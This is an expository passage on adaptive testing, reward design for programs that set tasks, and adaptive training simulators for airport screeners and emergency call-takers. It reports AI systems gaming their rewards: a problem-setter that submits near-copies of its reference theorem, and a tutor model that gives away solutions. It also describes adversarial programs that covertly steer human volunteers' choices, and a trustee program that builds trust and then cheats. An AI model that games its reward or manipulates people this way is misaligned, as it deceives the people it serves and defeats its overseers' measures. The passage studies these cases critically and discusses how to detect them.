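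Akhtar's own experiment has the same limit. In it, 286 Indonesian adults were randomly assigned an adaptive or a fixed reasoning test, and both groups got about half the questions right. The 212 who completed the questionnaires showed no reliable difference in interest, anxiety or expected success. Those who took the adaptive test thought they had got fewer questions right, yet they tried harder, judging by how rarely they answered in under five seconds. Only the adaptive group was told beforehand how the program would choose questions, which may have helped.

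The stakes were higher for the Dutch medical students, though the organisers counted only the better of their two results. At three medical schools, 1,432 students took both the usual 200-question paper test and a 135-question adaptive test on a computer, and the two scores correlated at 0.83. Van Wijk and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to everyone who had tried the adaptive test, including some students at four other schools, and 526 of 1,658 replied. Of those who replied, almost 80% had found it harder than the paper test, but 63% had not felt anxious and 61% had not felt like giving up. Because about two-thirds of the students did not reply, the true figures could be better or worse.

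Of 422 students who described their experience in writing, 112 missed being able to go back to an earlier question, and 87 missed the "I don't know" option that the paper test had. Another 87 said that they couldn't tell how well they were doing, which left them insecure, nervous or less motivated. Only this last complaint has much to do with getting half the questions wrong.

### What it costs to make the test gentler

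The simplest remedy is to aim for a higher success rate. Fink and colleagues propose 0.62 for PISA, partly to reduce anxiety and anger and partly because it suits how PISA defines its proficiency levels. The program subtracts (1/*a*) × ln(0.62/0.38) from the current estimate and looks for the most informative question at that lower level. With *a* = 1, the shift is 0.49 units, so Samir's sixth question would have a difficulty of about −0.02 instead of 0.47.

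He would need 17 questions where he previously needed 16. Losing 6% of the information matters more than it may seem for PISA as a whole, because the survey's first, rather coarse adaptive version, introduced for reading in 2018, gained only 4–7% over fixed tests. Fink and colleagues expect finer adaptation to gain considerably more, in which case PISA could give up some of the gain to make the test more comfortable for pupils.

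Longer tests also need more questions when they aim for a higher success rate. According to figures that Akhtar quotes, a test needs 100 questions at 50% success, 104 at 60% and 119 at 70% to reach a standard error of 0.2. Another study that Akhtar cites found that the extra questions did not make the test take longer, presumably because people answer easy questions faster. Kimura tried a compromise in which only the first four and last four questions aimed for 80% success and the rest stayed at 50%. That took 19 questions, against 16 for a test at 50% throughout and 25 for one at 80%. People got fewer questions right than planned in every version, mainly because the difficulties in the question bank were unevenly spread, and a test can't give a weak pupil the planned success rate once it runs out of easy questions.

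Test-takers can also choose the difficulty themselves. In *Self-Adapted Testing* (1987), people who picked the level of each verbal question got higher ability estimates than people who took a fixed test, and anxiety affected their scores less. Anxious people started with easier questions but moved to harder ones as quickly as everyone else. In *Differences Between Self-Adapted and Computerized Adaptive Tests*, Pitkin and Vispoel (2001) pooled the studies that compared this method with ordinary adaptive testing. Letting people choose the difficulty raised scores by 0.12 standard deviations and lowered anxiety after the test by 0.19 standard deviations.

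Letting people choose their own questions makes a test less efficient, since they don't usually choose the questions that reveal most about them. Vispoel, in *Psychometric Characteristics of Computer-Adaptive and Self-Adaptive Vocabulary Tests*, found the ordinary adaptive version quicker and more reliable. The higher scores on self-adaptive tests are also hard to interpret. If nerves had been lowering people's scores, the higher scores are more accurate, but an examiner could not fairly rank people who chose their own questions against people who had no choice.

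Telling people what to expect takes almost no effort. Ortner and Caspers (2011) tested 110 German students aged 16 to 20 and gave half of them a short explanation of how an adaptive test selects questions. Students who got the explanation before the adaptive test did significantly better on it than those who got only the standard instructions. An operator could go further and tell people that nearly everyone will miss about half the questions, without spoiling the measurement.

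However, warning people about an adaptive test does not stop it from feeling harder. About 90% of the Dutch students who replied said the information about the test had been clear, and most of them still found it harder. Letting people go back and change answers, which the students requested most often, might help more. Akhtar reports that this lowers anxiety but makes testing times 37–61% longer, a much bigger drawback than that of setting a somewhat higher success rate.

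### Who gains from an accurate score

The test gives the operator a better estimate of Samir's ability without changing that ability much, so any benefit to him depends on how someone uses the estimate. A teacher could use it to give him work at the right level. The Dutch progress test shows medical students how their knowledge grows between sittings, though their schools also combine each year's results to decide whether they pass. PISA helps governments compare school systems, so its two-hour test mostly benefits governments rather than the pupils who take it.

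Operators also use these tests to choose between people. One study in the meta-analysis tested 127 applicants at a personnel agency, and universities use such tests for admissions. An applicant who falls below the cut-off gains nothing from the precision and may lose a place that a cruder test would have given him by luck. That alone doesn't make the test exploitative, because most applicants would probably prefer an accurate test to a lottery before they knew their scores, and an error in his favour would have taken the place from someone else.

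That defence requires the score to measure what the operator says it measures. Ortner and Caspers found that the choice between an adaptive and a fixed test affected anxious students' scores more than calm students' scores. If a job doesn't require staying calm in examinations, an employer who ignores this effect will turn away some people because of their test anxiety rather than their ability. The standard error on the score report won't reveal the problem, because it covers chance variation in the answers, not the effect of anxiety.

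Adaptive questions can teach as well as measure. In *Testing Is More Desirable When It Is Adaptive*, learners who practised with adaptive quizzes did better on a later test than those who practised with non-adaptive ones, but only on content the quizzes had covered. The best difficulty for learning may differ from the best difficulty for measuring. Aas and Leithe describe a six-week experiment in which children in grades 3 to 6 used an easy, medium or difficult version of an adaptive arithmetic program. Only the children who used the easy version improved more than a control group.

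## How changing the reward turns an attacker into a teacher: two experiments

A program that sets tasks for teaching needs a different reward from one that sets questions for measuring. Researchers have learned most about rewards for teaching by having one program set tasks for another, because a software learner can fail thousands of times without getting discouraged. Dezfouli and colleagues, whose key-pressing task appeared earlier, also changed the reward of a program that interacted with human volunteers.

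### Mazes built to make a learner fail

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. It often fails on tasks that differ only slightly from those it practised, so it needs varied practice. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) had a second program build the practice tasks. The learner had to cross a grid to reach a goal and could see only the nearby squares. The builder placed the learner, then the goal, and then the obstacles one at a time.

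One option is to reward the builder when the learner fails, in the hope that a learner trained on the worst cases will cope with the rest. But the surest way for the builder to earn that reward is to wall off the goal, so that every attempt fails and the learner gets no hint of what it should have done instead. Nora's click-counting system would have the same incentive if it could send messages from a colleague's real account. Nobody could tell those messages from genuine ones, so she would keep clicking and learn only to distrust her colleague.

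Dennis and colleagues paid the builder for regret instead, which is the gap between the best achievable result and the learner's own. Nobody knows the best achievable result in a maze that a program has just built, so they estimated it by adding a second learner, called the antagonist, which earns the same reward as the builder. Both learners attempt each maze several times, and the builder receives:

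regret ≈ antagonist's best score − learner's average score

The method is called PAIRED. Scores for three invented mazes show how it works. Reaching the goal at once scores 1, slower solutions score less, and failure scores 0. In the third maze, the learner finds the way round in one attempt out of four and scores 0.80 when it does, so its average is 0.20.

| Maze | Antagonist's best score | Learner's average score | Builder's reward for failure | Builder's reward for regret |
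|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible: the goal is walled in | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Trivial: the goal is in plain view | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Just out of reach: one long detour | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A builder rewarded for the learner's failure picks the impossible maze, while one rewarded for regret picks the detour. Suppose we add a winding maze that the antagonist solves slowly, earning 0.50, and the learner never solves. Its regret is 0.50, so the second builder still prefers the detour. Once the learner has mastered the detour, the regret there drops to zero, and the winding maze earns the builder the most reward. The tasks therefore get harder as the learner improves, without anyone arranging them by difficulty.

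The builder is still the learner's opponent, rewarded when the learner does badly. It teaches only because the antagonist's score rules out hopeless tasks and the learner can improve by practising the rest.

Dennis and colleagues proved that if the programs reach an equilibrium, in which neither the learner nor the other two acting together could do better by changing strategy, the learner's worst regret is as small as any strategy could make it. If successes also score clearly higher than failures, and some strategy solves every solvable maze, the learner's strategy at equilibrium will solve them all too. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, and programs that train against each other don't always reach one.

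After training, the learners were tested on unfamiliar layouts designed by a person. On two hard layouts, Labyrinth and Maze, learners trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% and 18% of attempts. Learners whose builder was rewarded when they failed succeeded in 10% and 0%, and those trained on randomly placed obstacles solved neither. The version that rewarded failure used the same kind of builder and learner as PAIRED and left out only the antagonist, so the difference comes from the reward. All three kinds of learner did reasonably well on simple layouts, where practice on difficult mazes helped less.

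The same thing happened with a simulated one-legged robot, where the adversary pushed on the robot's joints instead of building mazes. When the researchers removed their initial limits on the adversary's strength, the one rewarded for failure pushed so hard that the robot's score fell to zero and stayed there, while the one rewarded for regret kept the task manageable.

### Regret has to be estimated

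The antagonist gives only a rough estimate of the best achievable result. If it can't solve a maze either, the estimated regret is zero, even if a better program would have found the goal. Many later methods dropped both the builder and the antagonist. They generate tasks at random, give each a score meant to approximate regret, and have the learner repeat the tasks with the highest scores. One common score is the best result so far on a task minus the result the learner forecasts. Another averages the amounts by which results beat the learner's forecasts, even though beating a forecast doesn't mean the learner did badly.

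Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked both scores in a simulator where a robot steers round obstacles. They collected 2,500 layouts, spread evenly from those the robot almost never solved to those it almost always solved. Neither score reliably picked out layouts the robot solved some of the time. The first was slightly higher on layouts the robot already solved often, and the second was so erratic that the training kept including mastered layouts along with useful ones. Much of the training was therefore wasted. Both scores depend on the robot's forecasts, and Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot, which sees little of its surroundings, forecasts poorly.

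They also tried a nearly perfect measure of regret, scoring only layouts they knew to be solvable by 1 − *p*, the robot's failure rate. This worked about as well as their own best method. The same formula did badly when they applied it to all layouts, because the impossible ones got the highest scores. The best possible success rate on a solvable layout is 1, so the failure rate there equals the regret. Rewarding failure is therefore harmless in this setting if someone first removes the impossible tasks. Employers and schools can seldom identify those tasks so neatly.

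Their own method scores a task by its learnability, *p*(1 − *p*), which avoids estimating the best result. The same formula gives the information in a test answer, but the justification here is different. *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and gives the learner something to repeat, and 1 − *p* is how much the learner could still improve. The detour maze scores 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. The impossible and trivial mazes score 0, as does the winding maze, which the learner could perhaps learn but has never solved.

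Typically, the program tries the current learner on 5,000 random layouts, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and draws half of the practice layouts from those and half at random. With a single robot, all the methods had similar success rates over the full range of layouts. Rutherford and colleagues' method did better on the layouts that each trained robot found hardest, and in three other settings. The method needs many extra trial runs and applies only to tasks that end in either success or failure.

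### Tasks that nobody could do better

A builder that measures regret exactly can still waste the learner's time. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze with the goal at one end of the crossbar, where the learner can't see which end is correct. It scores 1 for the right end and −1 for the wrong one, so guessing scores 0 on average, while someone who knew the answer would score 1. The regret is therefore 1.0, and practice can't reduce it. The learner can score at most 0.9 in the set's ordinary mazes, so their regret can't exceed 0.9. The builder ends up sending only T-mazes, and the learner may never become good at the ordinary ones.

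Beukman and colleagues' remedy works in rounds. When the highest regret can't fall any further, they fix the learner's behaviour in the situations produced by the tasks with that regret, stop the builder from using those tasks, and start again with the rest. The learner keeps its worst-case guarantee and can keep improving on the remaining tasks. Covering every task isn't feasible in a large collection, so in practice somebody has to decide when to stop.

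Learnability doesn't solve this problem either. A learner that guesses at random in the T-maze succeeds half the time, which gives the highest possible score, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A half-learned skill gets the same score.

### Newer rewards for the task-setter

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found a setting where learnability does poorly. Their mazes contain a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the door is just another piece of wall, but in a few the learner must fetch the key before it can reach the goal. They suggest that the final result alone gives too little information about such mazes, and they estimate regret from the whole attempt instead. If the learner's forecast rises during an attempt that then fails, the learner could probably have done better.

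Learners trained with that estimate did better than those trained with the two older scores. But forecasts can be too high for an impossible maze, so Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any maze the learner has never solved. This rule excludes mazes with walled-in goals, but it also excludes the winding maze that the learner was not yet ready for.

*TRACED* (2025) combines an estimate of regret on a task with a measure of how much training on that task lowers regret on others, and prioritizes tasks that score high on both. A person who learns to read sender addresses on fake invoices may also get better at spotting fake parcel notices, and counting only invoice errors would miss that improvement.

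Language models now set problems for each other in much the same way. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), this works remarkably well where a program can check the answers, as in formal proofs. A common reward for the problem-setter is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the solver's success rate, given only for problems that the solver gets right in some attempts but not all. *CompassPlay* (2026) objects that a solver can learn very different things from two equally difficult problems. It rewards the problem-setter when practice on a problem would change the solver in nearly the same direction as practice on a chosen set of reference problems. Compared with the difficulty reward, this raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics, averaged over three runs.

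The new reward also had a loophole. In a version for theorem proving, the problem-setter could see its reference theorem and learned to submit near-copies of it. After 75 rounds, 96% of its eligible problems were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

The formula *p*(1 − *p*) gives the same score to a problem solved 4 times in 16 and one solved 12 times in 16, but the easier problem can be a better starting point for new ones. *Question Begets Question* (2026) found that variations on problems the model solved 8 to 15 times in 16 kept improving it, while variations on problems it solved 1 to 7 times helped at first and then made it worse. This is probably because a variation on a hard problem is often too hard to solve at all.

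The most direct approach is to reward the teacher for the student's improvement. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, 2026), a teacher model writes problems for a student model and is rewarded according to how much the student improves on a separate set of hard problems. At the start, the student had solved none of the hard problems in 128 attempts, so each would have scored zero for learnability. The teacher learned to write easier problems that led up to them. This method takes a lot of computing, because a copy of the student has to train on each group of problems to measure how much the group helps. *CompassPlay* rebuilt the system and reports that 20 rounds took 109 hours of processor time, compared with 95 hours for 200 rounds of its own method.

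### Steering people with rewards they could keep

Dezfouli and colleagues used an adversary instead of such a teacher. They trained it on a network that imitated people's choices, then tested it on volunteers recruited online in three tasks.

In one task, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square. A smiling face meant they had won a cent, and a sad face meant they hadn't. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares, if any, would pay. It earned a point whenever the person picked its target, say the left square, but over the session it had to assign exactly 25 winning turns to each side. The imitation network had learned from 484 earlier players. The adversary got 157 new players to choose its target 70% of the time.

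The adversary could do this with the same number of prizes on each side because a prize counts as assigned even if the person doesn't pick that side. Dezfouli and colleagues ran simulations to see how the adversary used this rule. It put prizes on the target several times in a row until the player favoured it, then only occasionally, which was enough to maintain the preference. It placed the other side's prizes on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that side. If the player switched away from the target, the adversary briefly put prizes there more often. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after trying the other side and winning nothing, so the adversary put a prize on the other side just after they had left it.

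Each side had 25 prizes, so someone who checked only the totals might call the game fair. The adversary steered players through the timing of the prizes, which depended on a running model of each player and on how people in particular learn. When Dezfouli and colleagues tried an adversary trained against a simple learning algorithm on the model that imitated people, the target's share of choices was only 58%.

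It is less clear that anyone lost money by being steered. Someone who chose the target every time would earn 25 cents, the same as they could expect from choosing by coin toss. The adversary was rewarded for how often players chose the target, regardless of what they earned. People can be steered effectively without ending up poorer, so measuring only harm would miss some cases of manipulation.

In the second task, the one with common and rare shapes, the adversary played against 139 people and moved many, but not all, of the rare shapes towards the end. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that if all the rare shapes had come together, people could have stayed alert for just that stretch.

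### The same game with a fair partner

The third task was a money game of ten rounds, with the volunteer as investor and the program as trustee. In each round the investor received 20 units and could send any part of them to the trustee. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the trustee returned none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of it. Each unit was worth a cent to the volunteer. Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded 232 people playing with a partner that repaid at random, and trained one network to imitate their choices. They then used that network to train two trustees with different rewards.

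One trustee was rewarded for its own earnings and played against 209 people. It repaid generously at first, which led people to invest more, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The program learned this trickster's method from the reward and the imitation network, without anyone describing it. It earned significantly more than the random partner had.

The other trustee's reward depended on a fair split. It received no reward until the end of the game, when it lost a point for every unit of difference between the two players' totals. It played against 155 people and repaid more, and investments rose as the game went on. The gap between the two players' earnings was smaller than with either the selfish trustee or the random one.

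Like the selfish trustee, the fair one repaid generously in the early rounds to build trust. It needed people to invest enough to make an equal split possible. If an investor sends 4 units and keeps 16, the trustee receives 12 and is behind even if it returns nothing. If the investor sends 10, the trustee receives 30, and returning a third leaves both players with 20. If the investor sends all 20, returning half leaves each with 30. Both programs started with the same knowledge of people, and the selfish one went on to cheat only because its reward was different.

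An equal split can still be a bad result for the investor. If an investor sends 5 units in every round and gets nothing back, both players earn 15 units a round. The program then receives its highest possible reward, but the investor would have had 20 by sending nothing. The trustee in the experiment didn't behave like this, but nothing in its reward prevented it. The builders chose equality as the goal, while an investor might have preferred to earn as much as possible.

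The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study, which gave them some protection. But the game gave them no way to see that a repayment was meant to change what they would do next. Anyone who thought either trustee was generous by nature was wrong. On the hidden-influence account of manipulation, the fair trustee manipulated people too, even if they had less reason to complain. It also taught them nothing that would help against the next partner, whereas the maze learner could solve new mazes without the builder. The fair reward made the program a better partner, but to make it a teacher, the reward would have had to depend on how well people played afterwards.

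### Looking for signs of steering

If the totals can look fair, an inspector has to look at how people's behaviour changes. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues reanalysed the two-square task and the shape task using a network small enough for a researcher to see how it works. They fitted the network to the log of a person's choices, then calculated where that person's preference would settle if the same event kept happening. In ordinary play, a long run of unrewarded choices on one side led to a value of −0.24. Under the adversary, it led to +1.11, so going unrewarded pushed the preference the opposite way. The adversary mainly altered how people responded to not winning, and the researchers found no significant change in the response to a win.

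They propose that an auditor should calculate this value for each user of a platform and flag those who have drifted outside the normal range. The auditor would need only the platform's logs, not its program. But the normal range has to be measured in people whom nobody has steered, and they may be hard to find on a platform that has adjusted its rewards for years. Good teaching also changes how people respond to failure, so a flag would give the auditor a reason to ask what the operator was rewarding but wouldn't show whether the change was welcome.

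The method can also predict from ordinary play who will be steered most easily. The correlation was −0.60, and the 36% who resisted had been nearly indifferent between the options at the start. An operator could use these predictions to leave susceptible people out of an experiment, but a gambling company could use them to find such people. The scores therefore need at least as much protection as any other record of a person's weaknesses.

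### What could serve as regret for a person

A reward for regret would suit Nora better than a reward for clicks, if someone could calculate it. The closest equivalent to an antagonist would be a colleague who does the same job. Suppose this colleague fails 10% of invoice tests, 35% of shared-document tests and 20% of wage-offer tests. The last column gives the improvement a lesson would bring, as in the example at the start.

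| Lure | Nora's failure rate | Colleague's failure rate | Regret, in points | Expected gain from a lesson, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's invoice | 44% | 10% | 34 | 30 |
| Shared document | 40% | 35% | 5 | 10 |
| Advance on wages | 52% | 20% | 32 | 4 |

The system sensibly starts with invoices. After the lesson, Nora fails only 14% of those, so her regret there drops to 4 points. The wage offer then becomes the most rewarding message to send and stays that way, because the colleague's advantage is that he isn't behind with his rent, and no lesson about email will change that. For Nora, the wage offer works like the T-maze. The shared document has the opposite problem, because the colleague also opens such notices out of habit, so the comparison hides an improvement that both of them could make.

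Her own best performance is another possible standard. If Nora caught nine fakes out of ten in a quiet week in March, she is capable of that rate. This standard suits habitual errors, where she has the skill and only the conditions get in the way. But it can't be applied to skills she has never had, and a short lucky run would set it too high. Her result in the quiet week might also mean that she needs fewer emails more than she needs training.

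An operator can avoid guessing at the best result by paying for measured improvement, as Sundaram's system does. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, apply this to a tutor, a language model that helps with maths problems. Their student is another language model, which makes genuine mistakes but doesn't change during training. It first attempts a variation of the problem 16 times without help. After the tutoring conversation it tries the same variation 16 more times, and it can then see its own side of the conversation but not the tutor's. The tutor earns:

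gain = (success rate after − success rate before) / (1 − success rate before)

A student who goes from 20% to 60% gives a gain of 0.4/(1 − 0.2), or 0.5. The 1 in the denominator is a perfect score, which the formula assumes is the best achievable result, so the reward is the share of the regret that the tutoring removed. That assumption is reasonable for a maths problem with a known answer, but it would be a poor one for telling real messages from fake ones, since some fakes are indistinguishable from real messages.

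Hiding the tutor's words was meant to stop it from earning its reward by giving away the solution. Without further rules, the tutor still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, and the students gained just as much. Doing so no longer raised the tutor's reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training didn't remove the behavior. Macina and colleagues therefore added a fixed penalty for any conversation in which the tutor gave away the solution or said something false. Similarly, an operator who didn't want a system to improve Nora's score by frightening her would have to forbid that explicitly.

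The tutor also stopped following the good teacher's practice of gradually withdrawing help and letting the student work alone. The benefit appears only after the conversation has ended, when the tutor has already received its reward. For a human pupil, a later test would give a better reward than one taken straight after the lesson, but the system would learn more slowly.

Improvement is much harder to measure in people than in programs. The simulated student can take a test 32 times without getting tired, and Sundaram's system can train copies of its student on different problems and compare them. Nora can't be copied, so after an invoice lesson nobody can find out how she would have done without it. An employer could give half the staff the lesson now and the other half in two months, which would show the average effect. For Nora alone, the employer could pick one of several skills at random,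 teach that one first, and see whether it improved more than the rest. Each month would yield only a handful of answers, so the estimate of what helps her would stay rough for a long time.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as improvement. *CompassPlay* used reference problems that its researchers chose, which is fine when the solver is a program with no aims of its own. In Nora's case, the reference set would be a list of situations she wants to handle better. She could include invoices, leave out money offers, and say how many genuine messages she would be willing to delay to catch one more fake. Her employer has a legitimate interest in some of these choices, because it would lose money to a false invoice. It could insist on invoice training and leave the rest of the list to her.

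The reward would also need to include a penalty for failure. The maze builder can make the learner fail ten thousand times without penalty, since a failed attempt uses only a little computing. A person can lose an afternoon or some confidence in an attempt, and a builder that ignored this would keep setting tasks as long as they produced any regret. An operator can subtract a penalty from the reward for each failure, but would have to guess how much a bad afternoon matters to Nora. Letting her stop when she has had enough doesn't require that guess.

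## Training simulators that aim practice at a trainee's errors

Practice that goes badly can be worthwhile if it prevents worse performance at work. In the 1990s, the psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that lower people's performance during practice but raise it later. Examples include spreading practice over several days, mixing different kinds of problem, and trying to recall a text instead of rereading it. In an experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke (2006), students who had reread a passage remembered more of it after five minutes than students who had tried to recall it, but a week later they remembered less.

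Bjork explains such results by distinguishing how easily people can recall something now from how firmly they have learned it. Rereading a page makes it feel familiar, which helps for a few minutes, but the effort of recalling a half-forgotten page makes the memory last. Scores during practice and the trainee's own feeling of doing well are therefore poor guides to learning. A training system rewarded for the trainee's accuracy during practice would tend to make practice too easy.

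Difficulty stops being desirable when the trainee lacks the knowledge to overcome it. Someone who has never seen a detonator gains nothing from searching a packed suitcase for one. Trainees also need feedback, because otherwise they may practise their mistakes. The feedback doesn't have to follow every attempt, since people can come to depend on constant correction, but trainees have to find out the right answer. Some jobs rarely provide this feedback. For example, an airport screener who misses a knife in a bag will probably never hear about it.

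### Finding bombs in X-ray images

A screener has a few seconds to decide whether an X-ray image of a bag is harmless. The task is the same on a training computer, where everyone knows the bombs are simulated and researchers can test people on bombs they have never seen. Finding threats is also the screeners' job, so they have little reason to reject it as a measure of success. For these reasons, it is easier to show that this training helps than to show that a lesson after a simulated phishing message does.

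X-Ray Tutor, a program developed in Zurich, adjusts three things that make an object hard to recognise: an unusual angle, other objects on top of it, and a cluttered bag. It first shows each object from an easy angle in a simple bag. Once the screener finds the object reliably, the program turns it to harder angles, concentrating on those this screener misses, and later adds overlap and clutter. It tracks each object separately, so the difficulty stays close to what the screener can already do. A screener who is good at finding guns but poor at finding bombs will see guns at awkward angles while the bombs are still shown from easy ones.

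To measure progress, researchers can't simply count the bombs found, because a screener could find them all by stopping every bag. They use a measure called *d′*:

*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of dangerous bags stopped by the screener, the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless bags stopped, and z converts each rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Schwaninger and Hofer (2004), in *Evaluation of CBT for increasing threat detection performance in X-ray screening*, give the example of two screeners who both catch 90% of threats. One stops 11% of harmless bags and has a *d′* of 2.51, while the other stops 78% and has a *d′* of 0.51.

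Seventy-two screeners practised in 20-minute sessions over six months. After each image, the program showed whether the screener's answer was a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correctly cleared bag, and screeners could open a labelled X-ray and a photograph of the bomb. Four groups worked through the same four sets of bombs in different orders. Before each new set, the screeners took a test on its bombs, which they had never seen.

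After an average of 28 sessions, *d′* was 71% higher than at the start. For someone who stops 10% of harmless bags, a 71% rise in *d′*, from 1.9 to 3.25, would mean finding about 98% of bombs instead of 73%. The screeners also recognised bombs faster. But every group received the training, so experience at work or familiarity with the tests could explain part of the gain.

In two later experiments at mid-sized European airports, some screeners used X-Ray Tutor for about 20 minutes a week, while comparison groups were supposed to spend the same time on a widely used program that didn't adapt. The published results leave out the detection rates for security reasons but give the differences, measured in standard deviations.

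| | First airport | Second airport |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners using X-Ray Tutor / other program | 97 / 112 | 84 / 79 |
| Gap between the groups before training | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| X-Ray Tutor group's lead after three months | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| X-Ray Tutor group's gain on objects in the training | 1.19 | 1.77 |
| X-Ray Tutor group's gain on new objects | 0.92 | 1.24 |

The comparison group made no progress at the first airport and a little at the second. Bombs were the hardest threat to find at the start, but after six months the X-Ray Tutor groups found them slightly more often than guns. Screeners improved least at finding knives, perhaps because knives are small and have few distinctive features.

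These gains are large, but they can't all be credited to the adaptive rule. X-Ray Tutor also had a much bigger image library and could put any object in any bag, while the other programs reused fixed combinations. The test used X-Ray Tutor's interface, which only one group had practised on. A fairer test of the rule would give all screeners the same images and let the program choose the order for only half of them.

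Each new object also resembled one in the training. In 2005, Smith and colleagues had found that performance fell sharply when new images from the same categories replaced the ones people had practised on. Screeners may therefore have learned the shapes of particular bombs rather than how to recognise bombs in general, in which case they would do less well with a design that looked different.

### From the training room to the checkpoint

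Airports can measure screeners' detection on the job with threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. In *Adaptive Computer-Based Training Increases on the Job Performance of X-Ray Screeners*, Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter (2007) report that adaptive training raised detection of these projected threats, including objects the training had not covered.

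Some projected images look obviously artificial, so more recent work has checked whether they measure how well screeners detect real threats. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners' scores on these images predicted their performance in nearly 1,200 secret tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This makes the 2007 result more convincing as evidence about real threats.

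Half the images in Schwaninger and Hofer's training contained a bomb, but a screener may never see a real one in a whole career. People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, so a high training score may overstate how well someone will do at the checkpoint. Projection reduces this problem by making threats less rare at work. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, projected threats appeared in 2.9% of bags.

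European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores. According to Buser and colleagues, if the projected images are hard enough, about 100 of them give a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. They consider this adequate for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, where individuals face consequences. By the formula they tested, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images, and 0.9 nearly 390. An airport could reasonably assign an extra lesson with much less evidence than it would need to cut someone's bonus.

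Over four years, 5,717 screeners who trained with X-Ray Tutor for varying amounts of time improved strongly on yearly tests, although those who trained more may have differed from the rest in other ways. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2020), the newsletter of Schwaninger's research centre, presents a fourth version that also covers scanners with 3D images. The centre supplies the program that its researchers evaluate, so a comparison by an outside group would be especially valuable.

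### Practising emergency calls with an artificial caller

People who answer emergency calls get little feedback at work too, because American call centres review fewer than 10% of calls by hand. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes a simulator built with Nashville's emergency communications department. A language model plays the caller over ordinary telephone equipment, and afterwards the program lists which required steps the trainee completed or missed. In six months, 190 people used it for 1,120 sessions. Trainees could opt out of the AI sessions at any time without penalty.

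Trainers choose the type of incident, the setting and the caller's traits, such as age, distress and fluency in English, and use the results to plan what comes next. The simulator doesn't look for weak points itself. After trainers tried a prototype, the researchers found that the variety of callers mattered more than the number of incident types, which they had first assumed would improve training. Taking a heart-attack call from someone panicking in a second language requires different skills from taking the same call from a calm native speaker.

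Chen and Ma measured how complex each call was by adding three numbers:

complexity = required steps / 15.6 + departments involved + caller traits in play

The protocols are for police, fire and medical departments and have an average of 15.6 required steps. In 940 of the longer sessions, scores were 6.7 percentage points lower for each extra point of complexity. The rate at which trainees wrongly blamed the software for their own mistakes rose by 2.6 percentage points. If trainers gave the hardest calls to their best trainees, these figures understate how much complexity lowers scores.

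Chen and Ma place the most productive difficulty between 1.34 and 1.57 on this scale, which they describe as 1.34 to 1.57 times harder than average. Their formula doesn't fit that description, because a call with the average number of steps and a single department scores 2. A call in the recommended range would have to be shorter than average. The advice to aim for moderate difficulty may still be right, but trainers shouldn't use these numbers as a target.

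About 28% of the error reports trainees filed turned out to describe their own mistakes. One trainee complained that the system gave no credit for verifying an address, but the recording showed that the trainee had asked for the address, heard "123 Main Street" and moved on without checking the spelling or the cross-streets. Quality-assurance staff now compare each complaint with the recording before passing it to the developers, who might otherwise remove the steps that trainees most need to practise.

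Chen and Ma attribute these mistaken complaints to stress, partly because experienced trainees made them too. Stress may explain many of them, but the trainee in the example could have believed that asking for an address counts as verifying it, and would then need to be taught the difference. Most of the error reports were not of this kind, so an operator who assumed that complaints come from stress would miss real faults.

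The simulator's early reports summarised each call and listed everything the trainee had missed. These lists could be long after complex calls, and trainees found them frustrating and lost motivation. The redesigned reports pair each missed step with something the trainee did well in the same call. Among trainees facing highly complex calls, the share who completed their sessions rose from 76% to 89%, although the calls were no easier. There was no comparison group, so part of the rise may have come from trainees getting used to the simulator. Completing a session gives trainees a chance to learn, but the completion rate doesn't measure whether they did.

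Chen and Ma have not yet measured whether trainees handle real calls better after using the simulator. Its realistic voices don't show that they do, since Tripathi and Kapralos report that extra realism doesn't reliably improve learning and that evidence of transfer from training games to other settings is inconsistent. An emergency centre could test this by staggering new recruits' access to the simulator and having reviewers score their first live calls without knowing who had used it.

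### Why drilling the weakest skill can backfire

*PACE* (Chen, Zhang and Ma, 2026), from the same research group, describes a program that does look for weak points. It estimates how well each trainee has mastered each of 1,053 call-taking skills and facts. A mistaken belief lowers an estimate three times as much as a slip, and a correct step counts for less if the caller prompted it. The program also estimates how quickly the trainee learns and forgets. It then picks five practice calls at a time and is rewarded for the resulting gain in estimated mastery.

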